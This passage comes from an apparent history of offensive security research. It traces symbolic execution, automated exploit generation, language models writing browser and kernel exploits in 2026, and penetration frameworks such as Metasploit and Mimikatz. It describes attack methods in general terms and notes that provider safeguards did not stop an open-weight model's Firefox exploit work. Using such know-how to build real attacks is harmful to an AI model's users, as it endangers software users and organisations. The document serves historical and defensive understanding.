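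Symbolic execution tools therefore have to choose which paths to follow. Cadar and Sen describe several ways to choose, such as heading for the nearest code that no test has reached, or picking a side at random at each branch. A tool can also merge several paths into one, but the merged conditions are longer and harder for the solver.

### Waiting for solvers

James King, a researcher at IBM, began building a symbolic execution system called EFFIGY with his colleagues in early 1973. He presented the working system at a conference (King 1975), and most later work cites his account in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King 1976). Other groups had the same idea around the same time, and course slides from Tufts University list four papers on it from 1975 to 1977.

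EFFIGY handled programs in a small language whose only data were whole numbers and simple lists of them. When a branch could go either way, it normally stopped and prompted the user to choose. King tried it on a routine that looks up a value in a sorted list, and for a list of five elements it produced the eleven possible outcomes. This demonstrated the method, but only on a textbook routine. EFFIGY is therefore an ancestor of later tools and does not reach the first milestone, since section one requires real flaws in real software. King wrote that its practical use was "still quite limited".

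King also explained that the main obstacle was proving, at every branch, whether a condition can be true, which no program can do for every possible expression. EFFIGY reused the algebra of a program verifier he had built earlier and inherited its limits. The small memories and slow processors of 1970s computers added to the difficulty. King expected symbolic testing to become useful sooner than full mathematical proofs of correctness, but it still took almost thirty years.

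Cadar and Sen credit much better constraint solvers and concolic testing with making the method practical. Concolic testing, named from "concrete" and "symbolic", mixes symbolic execution with ordinary execution. *DART*, by Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, introduced a tool that worked this way in 2005. The tool runs the program normally on random values and records the condition at each branch. It then reverses the last condition, uses the solver to find an input that satisfies the new set of conditions, and runs the program again on that input.

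Mixing the two helps most when a condition is too hard for the solver. Suppose the program above compares x with the remainder of y² divided by 50, and the solver can't handle squares. A purely symbolic tool can't get past that condition. A concolic tool has just run the program with an actual value of y, say 7, so it can replace the difficult expression with 49 and set x to 49. The program then takes the branch, which gives the tool a new path, although fixing y at 7 may make it miss others.

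Godefroid and colleagues tested DART on oSIP, an open-source library for internet telephony, and found ways to crash 65% of its roughly 600 public functions. The figure probably overstates the danger, because DART called each function directly with no limits on the input values, some of which might never occur in a working phone program. But these were failures in software that other people had written and used, so 2005, 29 years after King's journal paper, is a reasonable date for the first milestone.

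According to lecture slides from the University of Milan, DART and a 2006 system called EXE started the revival. EXE came with its own solver, STP, and two of EXE's developers went on to build its successor, KLEE. In a 2008 paper, Cadar, Dunbar and Engler tested KLEE on all 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, the basic commands of a Linux system. KLEE's tests ran over 90% of the lines in each program on average, well above the coverage of the hand-written tests by the programs' own developers.

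The Stanford group made KLEE's code public soon afterwards, probably in 2009. By 2012 the computer scientist Pasareanu could list about a dozen tools from universities and companies, many of them open source. The second milestone therefore came about four years after the first.

KLEE needs a program's source code, which attackers and people who study malware often don't have. S2E, which came out of a Swiss university in 2011, works on compiled programs and the operating system they run on. angr, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, also works on compiled programs and is free to download.

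### SAGE at Microsoft

The method's greatest known success was inside one company, Microsoft. Godefroid moved there and helped build SAGE, which applies DART's approach to compiled Windows programs. Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar describe its use from 2007 to 2012 in *Billions and Billions of Constraints*. Microsoft used it to test code that reads files, such as image decoders and document readers. Windows can read hundreds of file formats, and a single flaw in the code for one of them could force Microsoft to send a patch to more than a billion computers.

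SAGE found about a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing turned up during the development of Windows 7. That share is especially impressive because Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, after ordinary fuzzers and other checking tools. However, the figure comes from the people who built SAGE, and it excludes the many Windows flaws in code that file fuzzing doesn't test.

Bounimova and colleagues describe a run that gives an idea of how much computation symbolic execution takes. A large Office application executed about 1.5 billion instructions while reading a 47-kilobyte file, and SAGE collected 25,958 conditions that depended on the file's contents. It reversed each condition in turn and used a solver to look for a file that would satisfy the result. The solver found 2,980 such files and showed that the other conditions could not be reversed. The whole run took about an hour, or 1.2 seconds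 for each new file. An ordinary fuzzer makes new files far faster, but almost all of them follow paths that earlier files already covered.

Solving took only a quarter of that hour, and no query exceeded the five-second limit. Most of the time went to executing the program symbolically, one instruction at a time. By then the solver was no longer the worst bottleneck, at least for this kind of code.

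SAGE ran on an average of 200 machines every day. The team built one system to record each run's failures and another to assign work to machines, and worked with the product groups to define hundreds of configurations. Nobody at Microsoft had to use SAGE, so the team won over the Windows and Office groups slowly, by finding security bugs that competing fuzzers missed. Few organisations could have afforded this, and Microsoft kept the code to itself. As late as 2014, *Fuzzing and Patch Analysis*, a talk at the HITB hacker conference, described outside researchers' efforts to replicate SAGE.

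### Zalewski's objection

Zalewski, AFL's author, asked in *Symbolic execution in vuln research* (2015) why such a promising method had so little to show, writing that its contribution could be seen "only with a magnifying glass". He called fuzzing "an extremely crude tool" by comparison, yet he was fairly sure that "dumb" fuzzers had found about 70% of the remote code execution vulnerabilities (flaws that let an outsider run programs on the victim's machine) disclosed in recent years. He attributed almost all of the rest to people reading code or testing programs by hand.

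Zalewski gave three reasons. First, the code behind some of the most-cited work, including SAGE and Mayhem, was secret. Second, researchers played down their tools' limits. Mayhem, a research system, had reported thousands of bugs, but most seemed to Zalewski to be trivial and in obscure packages, which made him suspect that it worked poorly on important programs. Third, comparisons with older methods came after the fact. Several teams announced that their tools would have found Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, but a bug is much easier to reach when you know where it is.

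The year before, an MIT lecturer took nearly the opposite view in *Lecture 10*, telling students that symbolic execution had "really broken out of the research bubble". His first example was SAGE.

Both may have been right. Zalewski was judging by public bug trackers and vendors' advisories, where most of the bugs SAGE found wouldn't appear, because Microsoft fixed many of them before the software shipped. His 70% was also an impression, not a count, and he had written the leading rival tool. But his main complaint still holds. If a method works only inside the company that built it, neither other defenders nor attackers can use it. He asked for open code, results that others could check, and tools that work on almost any program without much effort.

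In *SMT Solvers for Software Security* (USENIX WOOT'12), Heelan (2012) had already pointed to part of the reason such tools were lacking. Heelan found that modern solvers could readily handle the conditions that arise in security work, but that it was hard to describe each kind of problem to the solver, which usually required a purpose-built model. An expert has to build that model, so a faster solver doesn't remove the need for specialists.

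### How much solving adds to a fuzzer

Driller, which appeared a year after Zalewski's post, provided the sort of open comparison he wanted. It combines AFL with angr. AFL runs first. When it stops finding new paths, angr traces the inputs AFL has found, looks for branches AFL hasn't taken, and solves for inputs that reach those branches. It then passes the new inputs back to AFL. Because angr explores only a little way beyond known paths, it avoids most of the path explosion.

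Stephens and colleagues tried three methods on 126 programs from the qualifying round of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automated hacking systems. They allowed up to 24 hours for each program.

| Method | Programs crashed, out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| AFL alone | 68 |
| Either of these two | 71 |
| Driller | 77 |

Symbolic execution alone did badly, and AFL alone found 88% of the crashes that Driller found. Of the 58 programs that AFL could not crash, it got stuck on 41. angr produced new inputs for 13 of those, which led to nine more crashes, but it did not help with the other 28.

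The solver helped a lot in the 13 programs for which it produced new inputs. On its own, AFL had reached only 28.5% of the transitions between blocks of code that Driller eventually reached in those programs. The solver's inputs got AFL past a few checks that had blocked it, and AFL then found most of the remaining transitions by varying those inputs.

The gain of nine crashes, or 13%, also slightly overstates Driller's advantage. Its symbolic part had a pool of 64 extra processor cores that the plain fuzzer didn't get, although a fuzzer that is stuck may not gain much from more machines. DARPA designed the contest programs to be hard for automated tools, and it isn't clear how the result carries over to a browser, which is much larger and would give angr far more paths to handle.

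Fuzzers have since become able to get past the same obstacles with less computation. If a program compares its input with a fixed word, a fuzzer can copy that word from the program and try it, without solving anything. Two Six Labs' *Edge of the Art in Vulnerability Research* (2020) includes two fuzzers, Eclipser and Angora, whose designers tried to get the benefits of concolic execution without its heavy computation. Symbolic execution also became faster. SymCC, released in 2020, builds the symbolic steps into the program when it is compiled, so the program runs much faster than under a tool that interprets each instruction.

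Salls, one of Driller's developers, still thought symbolic execution was powerful but found it very slow, as he wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Fuzzing and Symbolic Execution to Identify and Patch Bugs* (2020). The last two projects in the thesis are about improving fuzzing, which he described as the basic technique most used in industry.

### Who uses it now

Most users of symbolic execution today are professional reverse engineers. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey of the field, covers its use in finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware, examining firmware and working out network protocols. Its main conclusion is that the method is practical only when users limit its complexity, for example by analysing just one part of a program or combining it with other techniques.

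*Fuzzing and Symbolic Execution*, a set of notes for a Portland State University malware course that was online in May 2026, suggests ways to deal with path explosion, including limiting the number of steps and telling angr which parts of the code to avoid. To follow that advice, a student must already have some idea of which parts don't matter, which AFL's users never needed to know. The notes recommend angr for malware and describe KLEE as a tool for researchers and people looking for vulnerabilities in open-source software.

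Professional hackers also use symbolic execution tools, but less than fuzzers. Two Six Labs wrote its 2020 survey for a team of expert hackers DARPA had hired as a human baseline for automated systems. The survey covers eleven fuzzing tools and five symbolic execution tools, including angr and Driller. It favours new tools, so it is only a rough guide to what the team used day to day.

Symbolic execution therefore has no clear date for the third milestone. Several of its tools are free and maintained, but a competent non-specialist can't get much from them without understanding how they work. Counting from DART, the lag to a commodity tool is at least 21 years and still growing, while fuzzing took 24 years from the Wisconsin report to AFL. Symbolic execution has arguably reached ordinary users inside other tools, such as AFL++, which has an optional add-on that passes inputs to SymCC. Users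 don't have to read any conditions to use the add-on, but they could find most of the same bugs without it.

The fourth milestone is also missing, because no well-known criminal case or incident report describes an attacker using symbolic execution. As with fuzzing, this is only weak evidence that attackers don't use it. Government hacking teams and companies that sell exploits employ specialists who can use angr, and at least some of them probably do. Ordinary criminals have much less reason to use it, because a free fuzzer will usually find them a flaw sooner.

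## Automated exploit generation and its revival by language models

Fuzzers and symbolic execution tools find inputs that crash a program, but an attacker needs an input that gives him control of the program, and until recently somebody usually had to write it by hand. In 2008 researchers showed how to automate part of this work. Over the next decade their research led to much-discussed papers and a $2 million prize, but no tool that an ordinary criminal could use. In 2026 general-purpose language models began writing exploits for current browsers and operating systems, and by the autumn one such model was free to download.

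### From a crash to control

A program that writes past the end of a block of memory usually corrupts arbitrary data and crashes. To take control of the program, an attacker has to choose which data to overwrite and what to write there, and the program has to keep running long enough to use it.

Many bugs never allow this. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, give the example of a program that copies 12 bytes into a space meant for 10. The compiler would probably round each space up to 16 bytes, so the two extra bytes would land in unused padding and do no harm. The source code alone doesn't show whether a bug is harmless in this way, because it doesn't show how the compiler will lay out memory.

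Modern systems add defences that make it harder for an attacker to take control of a program. Address randomisation moves the parts of a program to new places in memory, so the attacker doesn't know where they are. Non-executable memory stops the processor from running an attacker's data as code. A browser's sandbox limits what the code on a web page can do, so an attacker who takes over that code still can't read the user's files.

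Getting past these defences often takes more than one flaw. For example, an attacker who can write anywhere in memory gains little if he doesn't know where anything is, so he must first use another flaw to read memory. A browser exploit is therefore a small program with several stages, each of which has to leave memory in the state that the next one requires.

Trial and error works badly for exploit generation because a nearly correct exploit often just crashes the program, as a hopeless one does. A coverage-guided fuzzer, by contrast, registers progress whenever an input reaches new code.

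### Reading a flaw from its patch

Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, started from a patch instead of a crash. Given compiled versions of a program from before and after a security fix, their system had to produce an input that was unsafe in the old version but safe in the new one.

The method works because programmers often fix a flaw by adding a check that rejects bad inputs. The new check shows where the flaw is and which inputs trigger it. The system used an existing tool to compare the program before and after the fix, worked out the conditions for reaching the new check and failing it, and used a constraint solver to find an input that met them. It then ran the unfixed program on that input to see whether anything unsafe happened.

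The paper illustrates this with a program that reads a number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that many bytes of memory. The computer stores the number in 32 bits, so a total above about 4.3 billion wraps around to a number near zero, and the program gets far less memory than it later uses. The patch adds one comparison to catch this. Only three of the 4.3 billion possible inputs fail this check. A blind fuzzer would need more than a billion attempts on average to hit one of them, but the patch gives the solver the condition directly.

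Brumley and colleagues tried the system on five Microsoft programs and got an exploit for every one, usually within a few minutes. The fastest took under 30 seconds, including the time to compare the two versions. For three of the flaws, they knew of no public exploit.

In the paper, however, an exploit is any input that breaks a safety rule. One of the five let an attacker read protected files on a web server, and another froze the whole machine. The other three initially caused crashes, and the researchers got control only by repeating the attack until the program's memory happened to be laid out as the exploit expected. The method also couldn't handle a patch that fixed a flaw without adding a check, such as by enlarging a block of memory.

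Errata Security, a firm that turned patches into exploits by hand a couple of times a month, was not impressed by the paper. Its response, *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), lists five steps in the process: find what changed, work out which inputs make the changed code behave differently, get such an input to that code from outside, turn the bug into control, and adapt the result to different systems. Errata thought the paper automated only the second step, which was usually so easy that the firm had never considered it a step. The fourth, getting control, could take several days.

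This was a little harsh, since the researchers did get control in some cases, but the paper's set-up partly supports it. For the Internet Explorer flaw, they began by recording the browser as it loaded a page that already called the vulnerable function, so a person had done much of the third step, which Errata considered the hardest.

### A condition for the bug and a condition for the attack

The next systems started from the program itself. Sean Heelan wrote his master's thesis on generating exploits and announced it in *Game Over! Thank you for playing Academia* (2009). He took an input that crashed a program and used concolic execution to collect the conditions on the path it followed. He then added a condition that described a successful attack and used a solver to find an input that met all the conditions.

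AEG, built at Carnegie Mellon University in Brumley's group, also found the bug itself. Avgerinos and colleagues define an exploit as an input ε for which

Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true

The first condition is that the input causes an error, such as writing outside a block of memory. The second is that the program then runs the attacker's code. AEG derives the first condition by symbolically executing the source code. The second depends on the memory layout, so AEG runs the compiled program on a crashing input and records the addresses. If the solver finds an input that satisfies both conditions, AEG runs the program on it to check that the attack works.

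AEG limits path explosion by exploring only inputs that are likely to matter, such as those long enough to overflow a block of memory. This helped a great deal, as KLEE found only one of the bugs that AEG exploited.

AEG produced 16 working exploits from 14 open-source projects, and two of them used flaws that nobody had reported. It exploited one target, a network utility of about 3,400 lines, in less than a second. Avgerinos and colleagues concluded that it was wrong to assume untrained attackers would struggle to make zero-day exploits. The assumption still held up fairly well for another 15 years, largely because AEG needed source code and didn't try to defeat address randomisation or non-executable memory.

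In 2012 the same group presented Mayhem, which worked on compiled Linux and Windows programs and so no longer needed source code. In 2014 the researchers ran it on more than 38,000 programs. It found 13,875 new bugs at an average computing cost of 28 cents each, according to ForAllSecure, the company that Brumley founded with Avgerinos and Alexandre Rebert. Zalewski thought most of Mayhem's finds were trivial.

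### A contest and a company

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. Seven automated systems attacked one another's programs and defended their own. They had to find, prove and patch flaws without source code or human help.

DARPA wrote the programs for the contest and ran them on a simplified operating system with seven system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to read data). Linux has more than 300. These choices made the contest possible to run and score, but they also removed much of what makes real exploits difficult.

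Mayhem won the $2 million first prize. Brumley credits the victory partly to quality control. Mayhem tested each candidate patch to check that the program still worked, and its target was a slowdown of less than 5%. Sometimes it left a program vulnerable because the patch would have slowed it too much. Shellphish, the team behind angr, came third and put its system online, including the exploit generator. From 2016, anyone could download an automated exploit generator, so that year is a reasonable date for the second milestone, eight years after Brumley's paper.

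ForAllSecure used the prize money to turn Mayhem into a product, and in 2017 it won a multi-million-dollar contract with the US Department of Defense. The company soon found that it couldn't bring the whole contest system to market. It had to replace the simplified contest environment with support for real operating systems, starting with Linux. Potential customers mostly wanted a tool that found defects, built test suites and checked patches, so the company worked on those features first. As a result, Mayhem, the best-known exploit generator of its time, was sold mainly as a testing tool.

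### Why no commodity tool followed

Heelan returned to the subject for a doctorate in 2016 and reviewed the contest systems. In *PhD Thesis*, he describes a flaw they shared with his earlier work. Each system found a crashing input and then tried to turn it into an exploit in one step by rewriting some of its bytes. A human exploit writer usually discards most of the crashing input and uses the bug as one part of a larger exploit.

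The one-step method suited one kind of bug, an overflow on the stack, where a program stores the address it returns to after a function finishes. Almost all the systems were limited to such bugs. Heelan found nobody working on browsers, operating-system kernels or bypassing address randomisation. These targets and defences mattered most, so the generators worked mainly on software that was already easy to exploit.

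There was also an economic reason. In a blog post named after Brumley's paper, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Ollmann (2008) pointed out that only skilled reverse engineers could build a reliable generator, and they would have to keep repairing it as vendors changed their patches. They could already write exploits by hand fast enough to satisfy their employers. On the criminal market, an exploit was worth most within hours of a patch and very little a day or two later, so a slow or unreliable tool would earn almost nothing.

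Ollmann nevertheless expected somebody, probably a contributor to the penetration-testing framework Metasploit, to release a public test version "fairly soon". His economic argument has held up better than that forecast. The only people who needed the tool couldn't build it. ForAllSecure could have built it, but its customers wanted something else.

Heelan's doctoral research was on the heap, where a program stores data it creates as it runs. A heap overflow overwrites whatever is next in memory, so an attacker first has to arrange for something useful to be next to the overflowing data. The layout of the heap depends on everything the program has stored and released since it started.

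Heelan's first system, SHRIKE (2018), let a person write part of an exploit and mark where two pieces of data should end up side by side. It then searched for a sequence of operations that put them there. Gollum (2019) automated more of the work. It checked whether the ideal layout would lead to an exploit before starting the slow search for a way to produce that layout. Heelan tested Gollum on ten known flaws in the interpreters for the programming languages PHP and Python.

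Dividing exploit generation into stages made each stage small enough for fuzzing-style search, guided by feedback on how close each attempt came to succeeding. But the work still didn't cover kernels or address randomisation. *Greybox automatic exploit generation for heap overflows in language interpreters*, a thesis, called the problem "largely open" in its abstract.

| System | What it worked on | What it assumed or left out |
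|---|---|---|
| Brumley and colleagues, 2008 | Five patched Microsoft programs | The patch adds a check, and most attacks need repeated launches to get control |
| Heelan, 2009 | Programs with a known crash | Few memory defences |
| AEG, 2011 | 14 open-source projects | Source code is available, and two standard defences are out of scope |
| Mayhem, 2012 | Compiled Linux and Windows programs | A crash turns into an exploit in one step |
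| Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Programs written for the contest | An operating system with seven system calls |
| Gollum, 2019 | Ten known flaws in PHP and Python | Somebody supplies the flaw, and address randomisation is out of scope |

DARPA's next contest moved away from exploits. The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and asked teams to find and fix flaws in real open-source software, using language models along with fuzzers and other tools. To prove a flaw, a system needed only an input that triggered it. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, which made much better automated flaw-finding and patching publicly available. An attacker who uses those systems, though, gets roughly what a fuzzer provides, which is an input that triggers the flaw, and still has to develop the exploit.

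### Two exploits in March, 181 in April

Heelan returned to exploit generation in January 2026, when he gave AI agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a new flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. The agents wrote more than 40 exploits across six set-ups with different defences and goals. QuickJS is much simpler than a browser's JavaScript engine, but the agents got past defences that his earlier systems had not dealt with.

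Two months later, models were still much worse at exploiting flaws in a real browser than at finding them. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. When the researchers asked the model to write exploits for such bugs, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic said this gap was unlikely to last very long.

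It lasted 32 days, until 7 April, when Carlini and colleagues published the results of the same experiment with Mythos Preview, which wrote 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts, the model gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on. Gaining that control is a large part of the way to an exploit.

These figures come from a test that ran on Firefox's JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's sandbox. An attacker using one of these exploits against an ordinary Firefox user would still have to escape the sandbox before reading any files. Ben Asher and colleagues had already said that Opus 4.6's exploit worked only in a test setting.

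Second, 181 is a count of successful attempts, and many attempts can exploit the same flaw. A later Anthropic test counted each exploited flaw once. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several models 18 security patches for the Firefox engine. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into exploits, Opus 4.8 two and Opus 4.6 one. The tests differ in other ways too, but this eight-to-one ratio is probably a better measure of the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 than the 90-to-one ratio of successful attempts.

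Mythos Preview also exploited complete systems with their defences switched on. It found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of the machine. No human helped after the first request. On Linux, it combined two, three or four flaws to give an ordinary user full control. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

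After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had found flaws that an outsider could trigger, but Linux's several layers of defence had kept it from exploiting any of them from outside. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but couldn't write a working exploit for it.

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, as Anthropic didn't train it specifically for this work. This explanation fits Heelan's description of an exploit as a program with several stages. His systems needed a separately designed search for each stage, whereas a language model can read the code, write the next stage, run it, study the crash and try again. The older systems could also check their results, but they couldn't change the plan when it failed. Heelan had expected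 future systems to leave gaps for human experts to fill, but in these tests the models needed no expert.

Carlini and colleagues also expect some defences to become weaker. Many of these work by making an attack tedious, and a model can get through tedious steps quickly. The researchers still recommend defences that impose a hard barrier, such as address randomisation and non-executable memory. Mythos Preview sometimes got past randomisation, but it needed an additional flaw to do so.

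Specialised systems improved at the same time. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) describes VulnSage, which divides the work among several language-model agents. VulnSage produced about 35% more exploits than the best earlier system and found 146 zero-days in published software packages, which are usually much easier targets than a browser.

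Exploit generation helps defenders decide which bugs to fix first. From the source code, a standard defence seemed to block the FreeBSD flaw, and only trying to exploit it showed that the defence didn't apply. Xiao and colleagues found a similar problem with Microsoft's labels. Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws in their study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and took full control of the machine through one labelled "Exploitation Unlikely".

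### The 2008 task, 18 years later

Those Windows flaws are the closest match to Brumley's experiment. Xiao and colleagues tested the models on 21 Windows kernel patches, giving them only what an attacker would have on the day of release, chiefly the old and new compiled files, a comparison of the two, and Microsoft's short public description. As in 2008, the models had to work without source code.

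Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. Brumley and colleagues would have counted all 18 as exploits, but Xiao and colleagues required an exploit to give a user with few rights full control of the machine. Mythos Preview achieved this for eight of the flaws, at about $2,000 each, and none of the other models achieved it for any.

The 2008 system had a higher success rate, five out of five. But the five programs chosen for the test suited the method and had few of the defences that protect the Windows kernel today.

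Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, and few outsiders could use Mythos Preview. The research organisation Epoch AI ran a similar test with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Z.ai had trained it specifically on security tasks, according to Axios's *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026).

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that Epoch gave GLM-5.3 a Firefox release, some simple tools and the information public on the day of that release. The researchers told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. It decided on its own which changes concerned security and how to exploit the flaws they fixed.

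Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, report that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit was a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. This was a harder test than the one with 181 exploits, because the model had to defeat the whole browser. The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed, and computing cost about $1,000 per release. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, although Epoch had described it as a security exercise.

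| | Brumley and colleagues, May 2008 | Xiao and colleagues, June 2026 | Ament and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 5 Microsoft programs | 21 Windows kernel patches | 6 Firefox releases |
| Source code available | No | No | Yes |
| What counted as success | Any unsafe input | Full control of the machine | A web page that reads a visitor's file |
| Successes | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Cost of each | Not given | About $2,000 | About $1,000 |

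Brumley and colleagues presented their paper at a conference on 18–22 May 2008, and Epoch published its full report on 29 October 2026. An open-weight model that could do the whole task on a current browser thus came 18 years and five months after the first demonstration, and less than seven months after Mythos Preview's results in April. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, reports a similar lag of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models on security tests.

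The older research contributed little to the shorter interval. GLM-5.3 did not depend on a finished version of AEG or Mayhem, and nobody had built one for browsers. Language models are better understood as a new method for an old task, so the 18 years show how long the task was hard to automate and are a poor guide to how fast the new method will spread.

It is harder to say whether automated exploit generation has reached the third milestone, a commodity tool. The model is free to download, and Epoch designed its set-up to resemble an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. But the $1,000 covers only the final attack. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, or at least $16,700 per release, including early trials and building a realistic offline test environment. A criminal starting from nothing would have to repeat some of that work, though others could then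 copy the set-up.

The result also depended partly on luck. Against the newest releases, the published fixes gave GLM-5.3 only limited control of the browser. It needed another, unreported flaw to reach the user's files. Finding that flaw was part of its ability, since it did so by itself in every attempt, but Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Nobody has shown that the same attack works against later versions. Epoch also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, all of which failed. Ament and colleagues warn that a stronger model or better instructions might succeed there.

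Late 2026 is therefore the earliest defensible date for a commodity exploit generator, and only for people who can set up the software around the model. They would still have to get victims to visit the web page and avoid detection.

The 2008 paper warned that anyone who received a patch early "should be considered armed with an exploit". At the time, it took about 24 hours for 80% of the computers using Windows Update to check for a new patch. The warning was premature, since few people could do what the paper described, and most of its five exploits caused crashes. It is now fairly accurate. Windows Autopatch, one of Microsoft's faster services for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview could have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those machines received the patch.

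Mozilla and Google now update their browsers weekly, but a week is still much longer than 12 hours. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. This advice is hard for open-source projects to follow, because their volunteers review changes in public. Cornelißen writes that Epoch is most worried about router firmware and phone operating systems, because their updates often take weeks or months to reach users.

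## Penetration-testing frameworks and their use by criminals

A working exploit gets an attacker into one machine. To steal an organisation's data or encrypt it for ransom, the attacker must also keep control of that machine, find passwords and move to other machines undetected. Penetration-testing frameworks package exploits with tools for these later steps. They went from first product to free tool in about two years, far faster than fuzzing, and they are the only one of the four techniques with plenty of documented criminal use.

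A penetration tester with two weeks to break into a client's network can't write every tool from scratch, so testers had good reason to build reusable kits.

### What a framework contains

Early exploit writers usually combined the attack and its result in a single program. A program might open a command prompt on one version of one server, and anyone who wanted a different result had to rewrite it. A framework separates the exploit from the payload, which is the code that runs on the victim's machine after the exploit works. The user can combine any exploit with any payload built for the same kind of system.

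The April 2004 version of Metasploit, the best-known free framework, had 19 exploits and 27 payloads, which gave at most 513 different attacks (19 × 27). The real number was lower, since a Windows payload is useless on a Linux machine, but each newly contributed exploit worked with many existing payloads.

Frameworks also let attackers remotely control machines they have already broken into. *Striking Back At Cobalt* (2025) describes how this works in Cobalt Strike, a commercial framework for Windows networks. An agent called Beacon runs on each compromised machine. The attacker enters commands in a graphical program, and a server relays them to Beacon, which carries them out.

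An attacker who uses a framework needs to know which exploit suits the target, but not how it works. Otherwise, he needs somebody who understands memory layouts to write the exploit and somebody who understands networks to write the remote-control software. *Investigating the Ecosystem of Offensive Information Security Tools* (Duque Anton, Fraunholz and Schneider, 2020) compared free tools against a standard list of 14 phases in an attack, from gathering information to doing damage. Metasploit could help with nine, more than any other tool in the comparison.

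Some of the work still takes judgement, because the user has to decide which machines matter and avoid setting off alarms. A library of old exploits also won't get the user into a network whose owner has installed the patches, so criminals often email an employee a malicious attachment instead.

### From SATAN to Metasploit

In 1993 the security researchers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema published an essay advising administrators to break into their own sites before somebody else did. In April 1995 they released a free program to help, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN), which checked computers on a network for a short list of known weaknesses and showed the results in a web browser.

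SATAN found weaknesses but didn't exploit them. Newspapers still compared its release to handing out guns, and Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics over it. No documented wave of break-ins followed. The weaknesses were already well known, and other programmers soon released free programs that detected SATAN's scans. The lack of documented break-ins is only mildly reassuring, because few organisations in 1995 would have noticed a careful intruder.

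SATAN was an ancestor of the frameworks, but the first real one was probably Core Impact, which a company founded in Buenos Aires began selling in 2002. Immunity, the company of Dave Aitel, who had written the SPIKE fuzzing kit, released CANVAS soon afterwards. Both commercial products gave professional testers ready-made exploits and control of the machines they entered. The first two milestones both date from 2002, because a packaged toolkit is also the demonstration.

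H. D. Moore released Metasploit for free in October 2003 with 11 exploits. He and a collaborator rewrote it for the April 2004 version. The developers then rewrote it again in another programming language, which took 18 months and more than 150,000 lines of code, and released the result in 2007. Rapid7, which sold vulnerability scanners, bought the project in October 2009 and paid people to work on it full time. The framework is still free, and according to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Rapid7 also sells a version with more automation, better reports and support.

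April 2004 is a reasonable date for the third milestone, the commodity tool. That is two years after Core Impact and nine years after SATAN. Under a stricter definition of "non-specialist", the date might be 2010, when the graphical interface Armitage appeared, eight years after Core Impact.

Even eight years is short compared with fuzzing's 24. One reason is that the framework builders had no hard research problem to solve, since the exploits already existed and the new idea was to package them. Another is that the builders were often testers themselves, so nobody had to turn a paper into something a tester would want. Modesti, Golightly and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 hacking tools from academic research in *Bridging the Gap* and noted that practitioners design most of the tools testers use and are largely unaware of the academic ones.

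The first criminal use of Metasploit is hard to date, because anyone could download it without leaving a record. An early case with good evidence is Conficker, a worm that began spreading in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines. Researchers who analyzed it found that its authors had borrowed from Metasploit's exploit for the Windows flaw the worm used. Dating criminal use from Conficker gives a lag of five years after Metasploit's release, which is almost certainly too long. Conficker's authors took code from the framework rather than running it, so the case is evidence about criminal use of its exploit library, not its remote-control features.

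### Tools for after the break-in

Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, released Mimikatz in May 2011. Windows kept users' passwords in memory in a recoverable form, and Mimikatz let anyone with full control of a machine read them. An intruder who broke into one office computer could often find an administrator's password there and use it on the rest of the network. Delpy had warned Microsoft, which didn't consider the problem serious because an attacker had to control the machine first. He published the tool partly to prove his point.

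Within months of Mimikatz's release in 2011, intruders used it at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

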